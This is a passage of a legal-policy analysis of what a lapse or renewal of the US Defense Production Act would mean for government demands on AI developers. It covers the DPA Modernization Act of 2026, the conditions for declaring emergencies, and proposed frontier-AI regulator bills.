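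If the Pentagon had placed the earlier example's 90-day order for 60,000 accelerators at the start of December, the order would outlast the Act by more than eleven weeks. Section 717(c) lets the parties carry out contracts they made under the Act before a lapse, so the cloud company would still owe the Pentagon its computing time. But the company could dispute whether it still had to serve the Pentagon before its other customers. A developer that received an order to retrain a model would have a reason to stall until the Act expired.

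### What would survive a lapse

Four sections have no expiry date:

- Section 104, which prohibits wage and price controls without Congress's approval and limits compelled work on chemical and biological weapons
- Section 707, which protects companies from liability when they comply with an order
- Section 708, on voluntary agreements
- Section 721 (50 U.S.C. 4565), which lets the president block foreign takeovers that threaten national security.

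The president could therefore stop a Chinese company from buying an American AI developer even during a lapse. The table shows what would happen to the six demands.

| What the government might want | After a lapse |
|---|---|
| Joint research | Still possible under section 708, but without new Title III money |
| Computing power | No new rated orders or allocations under the Act |
| Safety data | Disputed, because the government could argue that section 705 lasts two more years |
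| A model on different terms | No power under the Act to compel it |
| A retrained model | No power under the Act to compel it |
| A halt | No allocation power, though developers could still agree to slow down under section 708 |

Section 708 is permanent, but it might not work smoothly if section 702 expires. Before officials can sponsor an agreement under section 708, they have to find a possible threat to the "national defense", a term defined in section 702. A court would probably keep using the old definition rather than make a permanent section useless, but companies relying on the agreement for protection from antitrust suits might still want that settled first.

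The government has managed without the Act before. The Congressional Research Service records an earlier lapse from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the Gulf War. In January 1991, President George H. W. Bush delegated similar powers under other laws. One was section 18 of the Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816), which lets the president place compulsory orders for articles and materials that only the armed forces will use. The Pentagon could use that section to get missiles, but the section doesn't mention services, and running a model or renting out computing time is usually a service.

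### The DPA Modernization Act of 2026

The main proposal for a longer renewal is House bill H.R. 7688, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Representative Warren Davidson, a Republican, introduced it with four colleagues from both parties on 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. The timing was probably a coincidence, since the Act was already due for renewal.

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 on 4 March and formally reported it on 15 April, according to Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation. The Congressional Research Service gives the later date for the vote. These are the changes that matter most for AI:

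| Subject | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Test for using priorities and allocations | What the president deems "necessary or appropriate" | What the president deems "necessary" |
| Control of the civilian market | Requires findings about scarcity and need | Also requires a declared emergency, and can last one year plus up to 180 days |
| Maximum fine for refusing a rated order or withholding information | $10,000 | $100,000 |
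| Government shareholdings | No express rule | Less than 15 per cent of a company |
| Year-end limit on the Defense Production Act Fund | $750 million | $2 billion |
| Where companies can sue | Several federal courts | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 | 30 September 2031 |

Deleting "or appropriate" would help developers slightly. The Pentagon could easily argue that an unrestricted Claude was appropriate for its work, but would have more trouble arguing that Claude was necessary while replacing it with other models. But the president would still decide what he "deems" necessary, so judges might not look closely. The bill also removes "or appropriate" from section 705, which would make it harder for Commerce to justify requiring regular safety reports.

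The rule on shareholdings would help the government by implying that the Act allows such purchases. But it would allow them only when a company could not raise private investment on reasonable terms, and that condition would exclude the leading AI developers more effectively than the 15 per cent ceiling. A Senate panel has proposed separate limits on the Pentagon's shareholdings, including an oversight board (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*).

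The bill would also set up a subcommittee on emerging technology, covering AI and five other fields, within the committee that coordinates use of the Act. The subcommittee would study how new technology affects the national defense and how agencies and companies could use it to fill gaps in supply chains, but it would have no power over developers. A provision requiring agencies to list all their priority ratings every year would probably be more useful for finding out how the Act affects AI, because the list could show how often agencies rate contracts for cloud services or models.

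#### Waiving the rules that protect suppliers

Under the bill, departments that use Title I could "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up purchases of critical technologies. The bill takes its definition of critical technologies from section 721, which includes emerging technologies under export controls. Commerce used its power over emerging technologies to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June, so the government could argue that frontier models qualify.

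Under the bill, Commerce might waive the rule that protects a supplier's regular terms, which could weaken a developer's best defence against a demand for a model on different terms. A developer could reply that dropping a usage policy changes what the Pentagon may do with a model and doesn't speed up its delivery. The bill doesn't define which regulations are "relevant", a problem the Congressional Research Service notes in similar waivers elsewhere in the bill. Commerce can already override the rule on regular terms, so the waiver would mainly strengthen an existing power.

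The bill's restriction on lawsuits could matter too, because a developer could challenge an order under the Act only in the D.C. Circuit. In 2026 Anthropic lost in that court but won most of its case in a California trial court. Appeals courts don't usually hear witnesses, so the developer might also find it harder to prove technical points, such as how much a retrained model differs from the original.

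#### Progress in Congress

In June Davidson tried to attach the bill to the House's annual defence bill, as the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) shows. Congress renewed the Act that way in 2018. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Negotiators hadn't released a final version by 3 December, so it was unclear whether that version would change the Act. As of August, no senator had introduced a companion to H.R. 7688.

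### When the president would need an emergency

The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as limiting all of Title I to national emergencies and natural disasters that the president has declared and to public health emergencies that the health secretary has determined exist.

The bill's wording is narrower. It adds the emergency condition only to section 101(b), which limits control of the civilian market, and not to section 101(a), which contains the ordinary priority and allocation powers. It also keeps section 101(d)'s requirement that agencies write rules for both "emergency and nonemergency conditions", which would make little sense if they could use Title I only in an emergency. The committee may have intended a broader limit, but a court would probably follow the text.

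The difference between the two readings is large for AI.

| Demand | If only control of the civilian market needs an emergency | If all of Title I needs one |
|---|---|---|
| A rated order for computing time | No emergency needed | Emergency needed |
| A model on different terms, or a retrained one | No emergency needed | Emergency needed |
| Pooling most of the country's accelerators | Emergency needed | Emergency needed |
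| Stopping one company's training run | Probably no emergency needed | Emergency needed |
| A nationwide halt by allocation | Emergency needed | Emergency needed |
| Safety data or joint research | Unaffected | Unaffected |

On either reading, an emergency would be an extra condition and not a new source of power. If section 101(a) doesn't let the government order a retrained model, declaring an emergency wouldn't change that.

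### How much an emergency condition would restrain a president

A president can declare a national emergency without asking Congress, and the National Emergencies Act doesn't define the term. Congress can pass a joint resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it. Trump vetoed two such resolutions in 2019, after both chambers voted to end the emergency he had declared at the Mexican border. Courts have been reluctant to question whether an emergency exists. A president determined to use Title I could therefore meet the condition quickly.

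The condition would still have some effect, because the president would have to use the powers "to address" the emergency he had declared. The energy emergency of January 2025 might support taking control of the market for electrical transformers, including those meant for data centres, but it wouldn't support taking control of the market for accelerators. To control that market, he would need to declare an emergency about AI itself, and his choice of emergency would limit what he could do. If he declared one over China's progress in AI, he could use it to defend pooling compute in a national project, but a nationwide halt would seem to make that emergency worse. If he declared one over the danger of frontier models, he could use it to defend a halt, but the national project would seem to increase the danger.

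The time limit would restrain the president more. After a year, he could extend control of the civilian market only once, by up to 180 days, and would have to report to Congress himself that the extension was essential. The total would be about 18 months. The national project that Berg and Ho imagined needed three years of spending before its 100-day training run, so a president could use the powers for the run but not for the whole build-up. He might try to start a new period after a short break, which the bill doesn't clearly prevent.

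The bill also doesn't add services to section 101(b), so the government could still argue that none of these limits apply when it allocates rented computing time.

### The amendment on retaliation

At the committee's meeting on 4 March, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment in response to the Anthropic dispute. It would have barred agencies from blacklisting companies that refused to let their high-risk technology be used in ways that could harm US citizens, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. The committee rejected it 25 to 16 in a party-line vote.

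Liccardo argued that Anthropic wanted "reasonable guardrails" against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had threatened to stop other agencies from buying its software. Davidson replied that the amendment was out of place in a law that usually has support from both parties, and that Congress hadn't yet worked out what to do about AI. The committee's chairman, French Hill, also a Republican, said the Act should be about managing scarcity and that he was wary of undercutting the government's authority. He added that someone will always object to some uses of what national defence suppliers provide, and that this doesn't mean the government is retaliating.

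Davidson had a fair point about where the amendment belonged, because the government blacklisted Anthropic under other laws. Hill's answer on retaliation is less convincing, because Liccardo was objecting to the government punishing a company that declined a sale, which is different from the government buying something for a controversial use.

Hill's view of the Act would also count against the Pentagon's threat to use it, since the military had no shortage of Claude. But the amendment covered blacklisting, not orders to supply a model, so it wouldn't have stopped the Pentagon from carrying out that threat. Congress therefore hasn't voted on whether the Act can override a usage policy. The Democrats who backed the amendment still supported the whole bill after the amendment failed.

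### What changes in January 2027

Democrats will control both chambers in the Congress that begins on 3 January. They have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon's contracts and investments, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). A stopgap lasting until 31 March would also give them a say in the final funding package, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). If it also renewed the Act to that date, they would have a say in the next renewal too.

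The Act's sunset clause would give Congress unusual leverage. If Congress passed Liccardo's amendment as a separate bill, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber. If Congress attached the amendment to a renewal of the Act, he could lose most of the Act's powers by vetoing it. Either chamber can also let those powers expire by not voting to renew them.

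This leverage is limited because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could block a renewal they disliked. Many Democrats also want the Pentagon to replace the munitions it has used, and the Act helps weapons makers get parts, so a threat to let it lapse over a dispute about AI would not be very believable. Democrats would have a better chance with a narrow amendment that some Republicans could accept, such as a rule that a cabinet secretary must personally approve any order for domestic surveillance. Section 104(b) already has a similar rule for chemical and biological weapons.

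### Amending the Act or writing a law for AI

Congress could settle some disputes by adding a few words to the Act. It could state whether a company must accept orders for products it doesn't ordinarily supply, as Baker recommended in 2021, or whether "terms of sale" include a usage policy, but H.R. 7688 does neither.

Some powers would need much more than that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer, describes three proposals for regulating frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The table compares them with the Act.

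| Power | Under the Act | In the new proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Block a dangerous model | No express power | All three: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act |
| Require approval before release | No express power | The MONITOR Act |
| Put government evaluators inside a developer | Only inspections and demands for information under section 705 | The SAFE AI Act |
| Limit how fast AI capabilities grow | Only through an agreement that companies choose to join | The SAFE AI Act |

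Congress could add such powers to the Act, and each renewal deadline would give it a chance to do so. But the rules would then lapse whenever Congress missed a deadline, as it did in October 2025. The government would also have to connect each decision to the national defense, which would be difficult for harms such as fraud or job losses.

A separate law could avoid both problems. It could also give developers a published standard and a way to appeal, neither of which they had when Commerce withdrew two of Anthropic's models in June. It would largely answer the major questions objection, because Congress would have clearly authorised the government to block a model. Developers could still raise free speech objections.

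These proposals wouldn't replace Title I, because they are designed to control dangerous models, not to help the Pentagon obtain computing time. They would also take time to have an effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers could release several new models before they applied.
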